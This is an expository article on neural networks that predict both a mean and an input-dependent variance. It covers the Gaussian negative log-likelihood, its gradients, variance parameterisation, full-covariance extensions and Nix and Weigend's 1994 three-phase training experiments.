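# Neural Networks That Predict a Mean and a Variance: Heteroscedastic Gaussian Regression

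## Predicting a spread as well as a value

A neural network for regression usually returns one number for each input, its best guess at a quantity such as a price or the length of a journey. A mean-variance network returns two numbers, the mean and the variance of a distribution. The mean is the guess, and the variance indicates how far off the guess is likely to be for that particular input. David Nix and Andreas Weigend set out the method in 1994, using ideas much older than neural networks. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022), which examines the method's problems, calls it the de facto standard.

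### Regression and squared error

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, to work out the orbits of comets from noisy sightings. Four years later, Carl Friedrich Gauss derived the bell curve now named after him as the distribution of measurement errors that makes the least-squares fit the most probable one. The *Linear Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* starts from this history because modern networks still use the same squared-error loss.

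Suppose we want to predict a journey's duration in minutes from its distance and hour of departure. The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant together. This is a neural network with a single unit. Deeper networks place layers of such units, with nonlinear functions between them, before a final output unit whose value is the prediction. A mean-variance network has a second output for the variance.

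The residual is the target minus the predicted mean. Training minimizes the squared-error loss, which is half the squared residual, averaged over the training examples. The half simplifies the derivative. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared residual, and it measures error in the target's units, here minutes. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, usually using a small random batch of examples at a time.

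Under squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction is proportional to the residual, so a trip mispredicted by ten minutes produces a gradient ten times as large as a trip mispredicted by one. The Gaussian loss of a mean-variance network changes this relationship, which causes many of the network's difficulties. Squared error also has a weakness, because one bad record can dominate the fit. *Dive into Deep Learning* places twenty points on the line y = 2x, changes one target to 10,000 and refits the slope. Minimising squared error gives a slope of 22.88, while minimising absolute error gives 2.00.

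For a given input, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible targets, whatever the shape of the noise, provided its variance is finite. A network trained on squared error therefore estimates this mean, even when no noise distribution is specified.

### Fitting the noise

A model with enough weights can overfit, which means it lowers its training loss by memorising chance details of its training examples and then predicts worse on new inputs. The usual check is to hold some examples out of training and measure the loss on them.

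Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* describes a case with 200 weights and 300 training examples, where the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance 1. The loss is half the squared error, so a model with the true weights would have an average loss of 0.5 from noise alone, and a model that ignored its inputs would average 1.5. After 50 passes through the data, the training loss had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.3, well below the true weights' 0.5. On 1,000 held-out examples, the loss reached a minimum of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes and then rose, typically finishing between 1.1 and 1.9. The average squared residual is twice the loss, so estimating the noise variance from the training residuals would give 0.4 to 0.6, about half the true value. Heskes (1996), in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, estimated the noise from residuals on held-out examples to correct for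 this underestimation.

A common way to limit overfitting is a weight penalty, or weight decay, which adds to the loss a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Each training step then also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. In the textbook's example, the final held-out loss with the penalty was roughly 0.75 to 1.05. Stopping the unpenalised run when its held-out loss was lowest did about as well, but that point can't be identified from the training loss.

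Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have enough weights to fit every training target exactly. Classical statistical theory suggests that such networks should predict badly, but they often predict well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that neither fact is peculiar to neural networks, because a very flexible model with a built-in preference for simple functions can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict reasonably. Wilson reproduces the effect with high-degree polynomials. However, predictions in Wilson's experiments get steadily worse as more labels are altered, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* warns against training on noisy targets until the fit is exact. It adds that weight penalties of typical strength do not prevent an exact fit. An exact fit is a bigger problem for a network that must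 also learn the size of the noise, because residuals of zero contain no information about it.

### What squared error assumes about the noise

The Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ² has the density

p(y) = 1/√(2πσ²) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root σ, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the target, and the precision, 1/σ², is large when the spread is small. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The tails thin out very fast: at five standard deviations the density is about four millionths of its peak. (A density is a probability per unit of the target, and readers who take it for a probability run into trouble.)

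The likelihood of a model is the density it gives to the targets that people in fact observed. Multiplying over independent examples gives the likelihood of a whole dataset, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make this log-likelihood as large as possible or, equivalently, make its negative as small as possible. For one example the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

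−log p(y) = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If σ is the same for all inputs, the first term does not depend on the prediction, and the second is the squared error multiplied by a positive constant. The same weights therefore minimise the NLL and the squared error, whatever the value of σ. In this sense, using squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise of constant size.

The constant σ² can be estimated after fitting the mean, as the University of Cambridge's *Probabilistic deep learning* lecture notes observe. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² equal to the average squared residual, so the maximum-likelihood σ is the RMSE on the training data. Reporting an RMSE beside a set of predictions already gives them a spread, which is the same for every input.

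A single spread for all inputs is often inadequate. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning assumes that the noise on house prices has a standard deviation of 100,000 dollars for every house. A house predicted to sell for 50,000 dollars then has a 31% chance of a negative price, and no single σ could suit both that house and one predicted to sell for five million dollars.

### Noise that changes with the input

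Noise is homoscedastic if its size is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if its size varies with the input. Journey times are heteroscedastic, because predictions for long trips are usually off by more minutes than predictions for short ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks* (2026) found that the variance of journey times rose almost linearly with the number of stations travelled in 2018 records of the Green line of the Montréal metro. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) also found a linear relation in data from a travel survey, but between the average travel time and the standard deviation.

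The spread of journey times can grow with journey length in different ways. If a journey is a chain of segments with independent delays, the variances add up, and a trip four times as long has twice the standard deviation. If a bad day slows the whole journey in proportion, the standard deviation is four times as large. An analyst choosing a formula in advance could easily pick the wrong one. A mean-variance network models y = μ(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ²(x), and learns both functions from data, so nobody has to choose the formula.

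A network that predicts a mean and a variance still assumes a Gaussian shape. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) reports that ambulance travel times in the Swedish region of Skåne have a long right tail. A metro trip also has a minimum duration set by speed limits and stops. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, it puts too much probability on impossibly fast trips and too little on very slow ones, even when its mean and variance are right.

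### Data noise and model uncertainty

The ambulance study also grouped trips by route and hour of day, and found substantial variation within 234 groups of at least 20 trips. This variation is data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is scatter in the targets that remains however well the mean is known. On a route with only three recorded trips, the predicted mean may also be far from the true one. Uncertainty about the mean is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

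Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can settle only the second. The Cambridge notes illustrate the point with three heads in four tosses and three million heads in four million tosses. Both give an estimated probability of 3/4, which doesn't show how much data the estimate is based on. A predicted variance has the same limitation.

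In regression the two doubts can be written as one line of arithmetic, which Heskes uses. With μ̂(x) for the network's prediction,

y − μ̂(x) = [μ(x) − μ̂(x)] + ε.

The bracket is the error in the estimated mean and ε is the noise. A confidence interval accounts only for the bracket, while a prediction interval accounts for both terms and so always encloses the confidence interval. The variance output of a mean-variance network is meant to estimate the variance of ε. Estimating the uncertainty in the mean takes another method, such as Heskes's, which trains many networks on resampled data and measures how much their predictions vary.

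Two qualifications apply to the common textbook statement that model uncertainty shrinks with more data and data noise does not. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce data noise. For example, some of the scatter in journey times becomes predictable once the model's inputs include roadworks. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some model uncertainty survives any quantity of data from the same source. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome at one input, while all the training data come from another input where the flip has no effect. More data from the training input don't reduce the uncertainty, but one example from the input where the flip matters removes it.

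In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that researchers have used the two terms for so many different quantities that the discussion has become incoherent. This criticism is fair for much of the literature, but it applies less to regression with a stated mean and noise term. There, the calculation above defines each kind of uncertainty, though measuring them separately remains hard.

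### Trusting the better reading

Once readings differ in their noise, treating them all alike wastes information. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity. The first reads 10 and has a standard deviation of 1, the second reads 13 and has a standard deviation of 2. The plain mean is 11.5. The classical remedy, inverse-variance weighting, weights each reading by its precision, which is 1 for the first and 1/4 for the second:

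(1 × 10 + ¼ × 13) / (1 + ¼) = 13.25 / 1.25 = 10.6.

If the errors are independent and neither instrument is biased, weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives the weighted average with the smallest variance, here 1/1.25 = 0.8. The plain mean has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first instrument alone.

Maximum likelihood gives the same answer. Apart from terms that do not involve m, the NLL of a common value m is (10 − m)²/2 + (13 − m)²/8, which is smallest at m = 10.6. The weighting comes from the Gaussian formula, which divides each squared error by that reading's variance. In a regression with heteroscedastic noise, each squared residual is also divided by the variance at its input, so less noisy examples influence the fit more.

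This weighting assumes that the variances are known. If the two standard deviations are swapped by mistake, the weighted mean becomes 12.4 and its true variance is 2.6, but the formula still gives 0.8. A mean-variance network can make similar errors because it learns its weights from the same data it is weighting.

### What a spread for each input is good for

The simplest use of a predicted spread is to rank predictions by reliability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, and that the average reliability helps her little. With a spread for each input, a system can act on the predictions with the smallest spread and pass the rest to a person. Variance is the natural measure to rank by when the loss is squared error. Bickford Smith and colleagues recall from decision theory that the expected squared error of the best possible guess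 equals the variance of the distribution on which the guess is based.

The second use of a predicted spread is to build intervals. Under the Gaussian assumption, the range within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean should contain 95% of outcomes. Suppose half of all trips are short, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and half are long, with a standard deviation of 10. The pooled standard deviation is about 7.2 minutes, which gives an interval of 14 minutes on either side of the mean. That interval contains only 84% of long trips. It contains practically every short trip, but is more than three times as wide as it needs to be for them. Using the separate standard deviations would give 95% coverage for both. A dispatcher sending an ambulance on a long trip needs the interval based on the 10-minute standard deviation.

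Predicted variance is most easily misunderstood when it is used to decide where to collect more data. It measures noise, but new data is most useful where model uncertainty is high. Collecting wherever the variance is highest would favor the roads with the most erratic trip times, even if the network already predicts their means accurately. The variance does help estimate how many trips are needed. The average of n independent trips has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so estimating a mean with a standard error of one minute takes about 4 trips where σ is 2 minutes and about 100 where it is 10.

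## The Gaussian loss and what it teaches each output

A predicted spread helps with ranking, intervals and planning only if training gives it the right size, and a single loss trains both outputs of a mean-variance network. Below, m and v are the mean and variance that the network predicts for an input, μ and σ² are the true mean and variance of the targets at that input, and r = y − m is the residual for a target y.

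### The loss for one example

In this notation, the Gaussian NLL of one example is

loss = ½ ln(2πv) + r²/(2v).

The error term, r²/(2v), shrinks as v grows, so minimising it alone would push the variance towards infinity. The log term, ½ ln(2πv), prevents this because it rises with v.

If a trip lasts one minute longer than predicted, r = 1. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, the log term is −1.38 and the error term is 50, for a loss of 48.6. With a standard deviation of 1, the terms are 0.92 and 0.5, for a loss of 1.42. With a standard deviation of 10, they are 3.22 and 0.005, for a loss of 3.23. For a fixed residual, the loss is lowest at v = r², and it rises much more when the standard deviation is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. A standard deviation ten times too small adds about 47 to the loss, while one ten times too large adds less than 2. At a factor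 of a hundred, the losses are about 4,996 and 5.5. The error term grows with the inverse square of the standard deviation, but the log term grows only with its logarithm.

### The gradients

Differentiating the loss with respect to the mean, the variance, and the log-variance s = ln v gives

∂loss/∂m = −r/v

∂loss/∂v = (v − r²)/(2v²)

∂loss/∂s = ½(1 − r²/v).

The formula for s follows from the one for v, because dv/ds = v. Gradient descent moves each quantity against its gradient. For a residual of 1 the values are:

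| Predicted standard deviation | Gradient for m | Gradient for v | Gradient for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −100 | −4,950 | −49.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The mean moves towards the target, as it does under squared error, but the step is now proportional to the residual times the precision. A one-minute error therefore moves the mean 10,000 times as strongly when the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 as when it predicts 10. This weights training examples by inverse variance, as with the two instruments. Nix and Weigend call it a form of weighted regression in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, and point out that it stops outliers in noisy regions from drawing the network's capacity away from regions it could fit well. If the predicted variances are wrong, the same weighting can stop the mean from improving, a problem covered in a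 later section.

Gradient descent moves the variance v toward the squared residual r². The gradient for v ranges over six orders of magnitude in the table, so no single step size suits it. The gradient for s is easier to work with because its size never exceeds one half when v is above r², although it can grow without limit when v is below r².

For a fixed mean, the loss is convex in s, so it has no false minima. It is convex in v only up to v = 2r², and it is not convex in m and s together, because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is −r²/(2v²), which is negative wherever the residual is not zero. The loss is jointly convex in the natural parameters, which one of the later remedies uses.

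### The squared residual as a label

The training data contain a duration for each trip but no variance. Nix and Weigend observe that maximum likelihood supplies the missing target, because their update for the variance output is proportional to r² − v, the squared residual minus the predicted variance. Training the variance output is in effect a second regression whose labels are the squared residuals of the first.

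The squared residuals that serve as labels for the variance are very noisy. If the mean is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the squared residuals average 4, the true variance, but half of them are below 1.8 and one in twenty is above 15. The network can still recover the variance because it uses the same weights for many similar inputs, which averages their labels.

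The variance head has to average the squared residuals themselves. If it were trained to predict ln r² by ordinary regression, its variances would be only 28% of the true ones, because under Gaussian noise the average of ln r² is ln σ² − 1.27. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) correct for this offset in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* when they analyse a linear model of the log-variance. The Gaussian loss needs no correction, because its gradient with respect to ln v, ½(1 − r²/v), averages to zero exactly when v equals the average squared residual.

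### Why the minimum lies at the true mean and variance

The Gaussian loss recovers the true conditional mean and variance even when the noise is not Gaussian. Fix an input, and suppose only that the targets there have a mean μ and a finite, positive variance σ². Write the residual as (y − μ) + (μ − m), square it and average over the targets. The cross term vanishes because y − μ averages zero, which leaves

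average of r² = σ² + (μ − m)².

The average loss at this input is therefore

½ ln(2πv) + [σ² + (μ − m)²]/(2v).

For any positive v, the expected loss at an input is smallest at m = μ. With m = μ, its derivative with respect to v is (v − σ²)/(2v²), which is negative below σ² and positive above it, so the minimum is at v = σ². The loss over the whole data distribution is the average of these losses over inputs, so a network that outputs the true mean and variance at every input has the lowest possible average loss.

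The argument uses the formula for the Gaussian density but doesn't assume that the targets follow a Gaussian distribution. Losses built from other densities recover other quantities. For example, the logarithm of the Laplace density contains the absolute residual, so the loss is smallest at the conditional median and the average absolute deviation from it.

This result holds only if the network can represent both the mean and variance functions. If the predicted mean is off by μ − m and cannot improve, the best predicted variance is σ² + (μ − m)². For example, if the true standard deviation is 4 minutes and the predicted mean is off by 3 minutes, the best predicted standard deviation is 5 minutes. Nix and Weigend describe their predicted error as the sum of the noise in the system and the misfit of the model.

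The proof also applies to the loss over the whole data distribution. On a finite training set, an overparameterised network can go below this minimum by shrinking its residuals towards zero, and its predicted variances then collapse towards zero too. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the minimum, either. Seitzer and colleagues make this point with a simple sine curve, which a mean-variance network failed to fit even though the correct answer minimised its loss.

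### What a mean and a variance leave out

A network that minimizes the Gaussian loss predicts the right mean and variance but may still predict the wrong distribution. Suppose a route takes about 20 minutes on half of all days and about 40 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in each case. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10.2 minutes, so its density is highest at a duration that almost never occurs.

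When the data are skewed, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives the wrong tail probabilities. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, their standard deviation is also 10 minutes. A Gaussian with these values assigns a probability of 16% to negative delays and 0.13% to delays of more than 40 minutes, when the true probability of such long delays is 1.8%.

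Rare large errors inflate the variance wherever they might occur. If 99% of trips have a standard deviation of 2 minutes and 1% have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the overall standard deviation is 4.5 minutes. The nominal 95% interval contains 99% of trips, but a 40-minute error is nine standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible under a Gaussian. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 74% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

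Nix and Weigend note that their method works with any single-peaked distribution that has a formula, and a mixture of several Gaussians can represent several peaks. Each change requires a new loss and more outputs.

### Keeping the variance positive

The last layer of a network can produce any real number, so another function must turn its raw output a into a positive variance. Nix and Weigend use the exponential, v = exp(a), which makes the raw output the log-variance. Seitzer and colleagues use the softplus, v = ln(1 + exp(a)), as does *Variational Variance* (2020). The softplus is close to exp(a) when a is very negative and close to a itself when a is large.

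The exponential and the softplus behave alike at small variances and differently at large ones. Suppose v is 100 where the squared residuals are 1. With the exponential, a has to fall from 4.6 to 0, and the gradient of the loss with respect to a is 0.495. With the softplus, a has to fall from 100 to 0.54, and the gradient is about 0.005. An overestimated variance therefore shrinks far more slowly with the softplus.

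The softplus handles a sudden outlier better than the exponential. Suppose that v = 1, the residual is 100, and a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.001 is applied directly to the raw output a. With the exponential, a rises by 5, which multiplies the variance by about 148. With the softplus, the variance rises from 1 to 3.7. Real training changes the weights, and many optimisers rescale the gradients, so these figures only indicate the tendency of each function. Both functions allow variances very close to zero, so programmers often add a small floor.

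### Starting values and units

Random initial weights would give some examples larger variances than others before the network had learned anything, so the mean would be fitted with arbitrary weights on the data. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend starting with the same variance for every example, so that all examples contribute equally. A simple way to do this is to set the final weights of the variance head near zero, so that its constant term determines the output.

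The natural choice of constant variance is the average squared residual, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate when the noise has the same size everywhere. Nix and Weigend first train the mean, then initialize the constant term of their exponential output to the logarithm of the trained mean's mean squared error. If the targets have unit variance and the untrained mean is near zero, the average squared residual is about 1, so the constant term should start at 0 for an exponential output and 0.54 for a softplus output.

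Standardising gives the targets unit variance by subtracting their average A and dividing by their standard deviation B, both computed on the training data alone. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) standardises inputs and targets this way, although the output variance in its experiments is fixed. A predicted mean m and variance v become A + Bm and B²v in the original units.

Standardising the targets adds the same constant to every example's loss, so it changes the path of training but not the best predictions. If journey times are in seconds and typical errors are 600 seconds, the variance is 360,000. The network's raw variance output would have to rise from near zero to 360,000 with a softplus, or to 12.8 with an exponential. On standardised targets, either can start close to the value it needs.

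### One trunk or two networks

The mean and variance can come from separate networks or from two heads on a shared trunk, the layers that turn the input into features. Nix and Weigend recommend separate hidden units when the two functions depend on the input in unrelated ways. They warn against attaching the variance output directly to the mean's hidden units, because it can then combine only features tailored to the mean, and they report worse results with that design. Sluijterman and colleagues note that modern implementations still typically just add a second output node.

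Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, give the case for a shared trunk. If the inputs are photographs, both functions need features such as edge detectors, and learning these twice wastes computation. But sharing lets gradients from the variance head change the features on which the mean depends, and makes it harder to give the two functions different weight penalties. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that the two functions often need different penalties, because the mean can be curved while the variance is constant.

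With a shared trunk and a log-variance output, one training step looks like this:

```
x, y = next batch of inputs and standardised targets
h = trunk(x)
m = mean_head(h)
s = variance_head(h)              # log-variance
r = y - m
loss = average(0.5 * (ln(2*pi) + s + r*r*exp(-s)))
weights = weights - step_size * gradient(loss, weights)
```

Writing the loss in terms of s avoids dividing by a variance that the computer may have rounded to zero. Many implementations omit the constant ln(2π), which does not affect the gradients, so loss values from different programs may not be comparable.

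*Tactile Reconstruction of Contact Task Frames and Forces for Hybrid Force/Motion Control* (2026) uses this form of the loss without the constant. Its network has six outputs, each with its own log-variance, and was trained and evaluated on 10,000 labelled samples. Training the means and log-variances together from the start did not converge reliably, so the final procedure first trains with constant noise and then fine-tunes every weight, including those for the log-variances, at a lower learning rate.

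### Several targets at once

With d targets, the simplest choice is to predict a separate variance for each and add up the d losses. This is a diagonal covariance, and it assumes that the errors are uncorrelated once the input is known. A full covariance matrix Σ also describes how the errors move together. Its loss is

½ [d ln(2π) + ln det Σ + rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r],

where r is now the vector of residuals and det Σ is the determinant. The earlier proof carries over, so the average loss is smallest at the true conditional mean and covariance.

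The covariance matrix Σ has to be positive definite, which means that every weighted combination of the targets has a positive variance. To guarantee this, the network outputs a Cholesky factor, a lower-triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries, and the covariance is Σ = LLᵀ. Then ln det Σ is twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. The program solves Lz = r for z, one row at a time, and the error term is the sum of the squares of z's entries, so Σ never has to be inverted.

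Suppose two trips share a road, their errors each have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the correlation between the errors is 0.8. The rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If both trips run one minute late, z is (1, 0.33) and the loss is 1.88. If one is a minute late and the other a minute early, z is (1, −3) and the loss is 6.33. A diagonal covariance gives 2.84 in both cases. The full covariance can also be used to update the prediction for one trip after observing the other. If the first trip is a minute late, the expected error of the second becomes 0.8 minutes and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6.

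A Cholesky factor for d targets has d(d + 1)/2 entries, so the network must predict 21 covariance parameters for six targets and 528 for 32. The labels for the covariance are also less informative, because the squared residual becomes the matrix rrᵀ, which has positive variance in only one direction. As a compromise, *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition* (2024) uses one covariance matrix for all inputs and a single scale that varies with the input. The errors can then grow or shrink together, but their correlations stay the same.

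Shukla, Salzmann and Alahi (2024), in *TIC-TAC*, tested how much a full covariance helps on twelve public datasets, using a random quarter of the columns as inputs and the rest as targets. For each target in turn, they updated its prediction from the true values of all the others, using the predicted covariance, and measured the average absolute error. Networks with a full covariance had smaller errors than those with a diagonal one on all twelve datasets, but they beat a network trained only on squared error on just seven. With a diagonal covariance, the other targets' true values don't change the prediction, so the score is the error of the predicted mean. That error was larger than the squared-error network's on every dataset.

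Shukla and colleagues' own method, the Taylor Induced Covariance, computes part of the covariance from the slope and curvature of the predicted mean, because they reason that targets scatter more where the prediction changes quickly. A learned matrix accounts for noise unrelated to slope. The method had the smallest error on ten of the twelve datasets. On synthetic data, its advantage over an ordinary full covariance grew with the number of targets. Its log-likelihood was −7.6 against −8.2 at four targets, and −39.7 against −67.2 at twenty. But Shukla and colleagues evaluated every method on its own training data, arguing that too few samples would make the covariance nearly singular. The results therefore show how well each method fits, but not whether the larger matrices overfit.

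Computing the curvature is also slow. *Towards Self-Supervised Covariance Estimation in Deep Heteroscedastic Regression* (Shukla, Shameem and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,961 milliseconds for the Taylor method with 32 targets, against 4.7 for a new method that does not use the residual as a label. For each training input, the new method finds the nearest other inputs and computes the covariance of their targets, giving closer neighbours more weight. The network then learns to match this covariance, which serves as a pseudo-label, under a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another.

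In a similar experiment on the twelve datasets, the new method had a lower mean squared error than the Taylor method on all twelve and a lower NLL on eight. Its weakness is that neighbouring inputs have different true means where the mean is steep, so the spread of their targets includes that difference as well as the noise. The labels also depend on a sensible measure of how close two inputs are, which is hard to define for images. The new method alone did not match the Taylor method at estimating human poses from photographs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that the low-dimensional summaries of the images gave inaccurate labels. Training with the pseudo-labels for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and then switching to the Gaussian NLL, with the Taylor covariance throughout, did better than either method alone.

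## Nix and Weigend's network of 1994

Nix and Weigend developed the method for a single target in a series of conference papers, and left the full covariance matrix as an extension. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution* (1994), presented at an IEEE neural networks conference in Orlando, derives the Gaussian loss and its weight updates and tests them on one synthetic problem. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, a paper for the NIPS machine-learning conference later that year, gives a three-phase training procedure and adds a test on laser measurements.

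### Similar work in the same year

At the Orlando conference, *Estimating data dispersion using neural networks* (Boyd and White, 1994) also described a network that learned a conditional variance "without explicit targets". Boyd and White trained it to approximate a whole probability density and obtained the variance from that fit. They tried it on one simple problem and called the results promising.

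Christopher Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) had already proposed a more general method in February. In it, a network sets the mean, standard deviation and mixing weight of each Gaussian in a mixture. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the density. For one target and three Gaussians, the network has nine outputs.

Bishop's first test was an inverse problem, in which a cause is recovered from its effect. He generated 1,000 points from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) plus a little uniform noise and trained networks to predict t from x. For middling values of x, t has three possible values. A network trained on squared error predicted their average, which often matched none of them, while a mixture of three Gaussians recovered all three branches. Bishop also computed the mean and input-dependent variance of the fitted mixture, which are what an ideal mean-variance network would predict.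 He judged them a poor description of the data wherever t had several values.

A mixture density network with a single Gaussian has a mixing weight of 1 and reduces to a mean-variance network. Bishop and Qazaz later described Nix and Weigend's work as this special case. Nix and Weigend cited Bishop's report and thanked him for discussions, but preferred to assume one shape for the noise distribution because estimating the whole distribution takes much more data. Early in 1995, Williams's *Using Neural Networks to Model Conditional Multivariate Densities* extended input-dependent error bars to several targets with correlated errors.

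### A variance unit with its own hidden layer

Nix and Weigend started with an ordinary network with one hidden layer and a linear output for the mean. They added a second output unit, which uses an exponential function to keep the variance positive, and gave it its own hidden layer. That layer receives the raw inputs and the values of the mean's hidden units.

The variance unit in Nix and Weigend's network can reuse features learned for the mean, and it can build new ones from the inputs where those features don't help. Nix and Weigend chose this design because they judged that the mean and variance functions partly overlapped in both of their test problems. In the synthetic problem, for example, both functions contain the factor sin(5x). Bishop's network instead connects every output to the same hidden units.

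The design gives the variance many more weights than the mean. The synthetic test used one input and ten hidden units for each function, which comes to 31 weights for the mean and 131 for the variance if every unit has a constant term. The laser test used 12 hidden units for the mean and 30 for the variance, because Nix and Weigend did not know how complicated the variance function would be. By the same count, that comes to 325 weights for the mean and 1,171 for the variance.

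Later papers often describe a simpler network. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trace the use of two separate networks to Nix and Weigend and to Bishop. Sluijterman and colleagues depict the original design as two sub-networks that share only the input layer. Neither description matches the network in the NIPS paper or Bishop's network, which has a single hidden layer. The abstract of the IEEE paper mentions only an auxiliary output unit, which is compatible with either design.

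Engineers still weigh these options. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), which is about how radio signals weaken between transmitter and receiver, compares a fully shared network, a shared trunk with two output layers, and two separate networks, partly to find out whether any of them trains less stably than the others.

### Training in three phases

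Nix and Weigend warned that training both outputs together from the start often leads to a poor local minimum. The loss divides each squared residual by the predicted variance, which early in training mostly reflects how well the network has fit each example so far. Examples with large early errors therefore look noisy and get less weight than those with small errors, so the network hardly improves its mean predictions for them afterwards. Nix and Weigend avoided this by keeping the variance constant until the network predicted the mean reasonably well.

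In phase 1, Nix and Weigend trained only the mean. They split the data at random into halves A and B and trained on A with ordinary squared error. After each pass through A, they measured the squared error on B, and they stopped training where it was lowest.

**Phase 2, the variance alone.** They attached the variance unit and its hidden layer, froze the mean's weights, and trained the variance on the squared residuals of half B, using half A to decide when to stop. They swapped the halves because a mean that has overfitted A leaves residuals there that are too small, and a variance trained on them could be far too low. Half B had some influence on the mean, since it decided when phase 1 stopped, but the mean's weights were never adjusted to fit B's targets.

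In phase 3, Nix and Weigend trained the mean and variance together. They split all the data again into new halves A′ and B′, unfroze every weight and minimised the full Gaussian loss on A′, stopping where the loss on B′ was lowest. This was the first phase in which the predicted variances weighted the examples, which Nix and Weigend expected to improve the mean.

Phase 3 also lacks the protection of phase 2, so early stopping is the only safeguard left. The variance is again fitted to residuals on the same examples as the mean, and about half of B′ comes from the old half A, on which the mean was already trained.

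Nix and Weigend did not test what happens without the phases, but Sluijterman and colleagues did nearly thirty years later. Nix and Weigend acknowledged that with few, noisy data the fitted mean depends heavily on how the examples are split into halves, and that the variance can overfit as well as the mean. As remedies they suggested forcing the variance to be a smooth function of the input, pruning weights, and averaging several networks trained on resampled data.

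### A problem with known noise

In the synthetic test, x is uniform between 0 and π/2, the true mean is sin(3x) sin(5x) and the noise is Gaussian with variance

σ²(x) = 0.02 + 0.25 [1 − sin(5x)]².

The standard deviation of the noise therefore varies about sevenfold, from 0.14 to 1.01. Nix and Weigend trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 new ones. The normalised error in the table is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the targets, so always predicting the average target would score 1.

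| Evaluation on 100,000 new points | Normalised error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 (mean alone) | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After phase 2 (variance alone) | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After phase 3 (both together) | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

Even the true mean leaves 56% of the targets' variance unexplained, because most of the scatter is noise. Learning the variance, with the predicted mean unchanged, removed nearly three quarters of the gap between the initial loss and the ideal loss. After training the mean and variance together, about 5% of the gap remained. The predicted mean's excess error over the true function also fell, from 0.030 to 0.007.

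Nix and Weigend attribute the better mean to the weighting, and the pattern of the gains supports this. The fit improved most where the noise is low, roughly below x = 0.6, and slightly worsened where the noise is high. But joint training also trained the mean on about 250 examples from half B that its earlier training had not used. Nix and Weigend report no run that separates the benefit of the weighting from that of the extra data.

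The predicted standard deviations were close to the right size. Of the new residuals, 67.0% lay within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute residual was 0.548. Even the true standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.584, because a noisy input often produces a small error by chance. A network could hardly do much better on this problem, which had one input, plenty of data for its size and noise of exactly the assumed shape.

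### The laser series

The second data set came from the Santa Fe Time Series Competition and records the fluctuating intensity of a laser. Wan (1994) calls this series chaotic in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*. The network predicted each value from the 25 before it, so the 1,000 measurements gave 975 training examples. Nix and Weigend increased this to 31,200 by using a Fourier transform to interpolate between the measurements.

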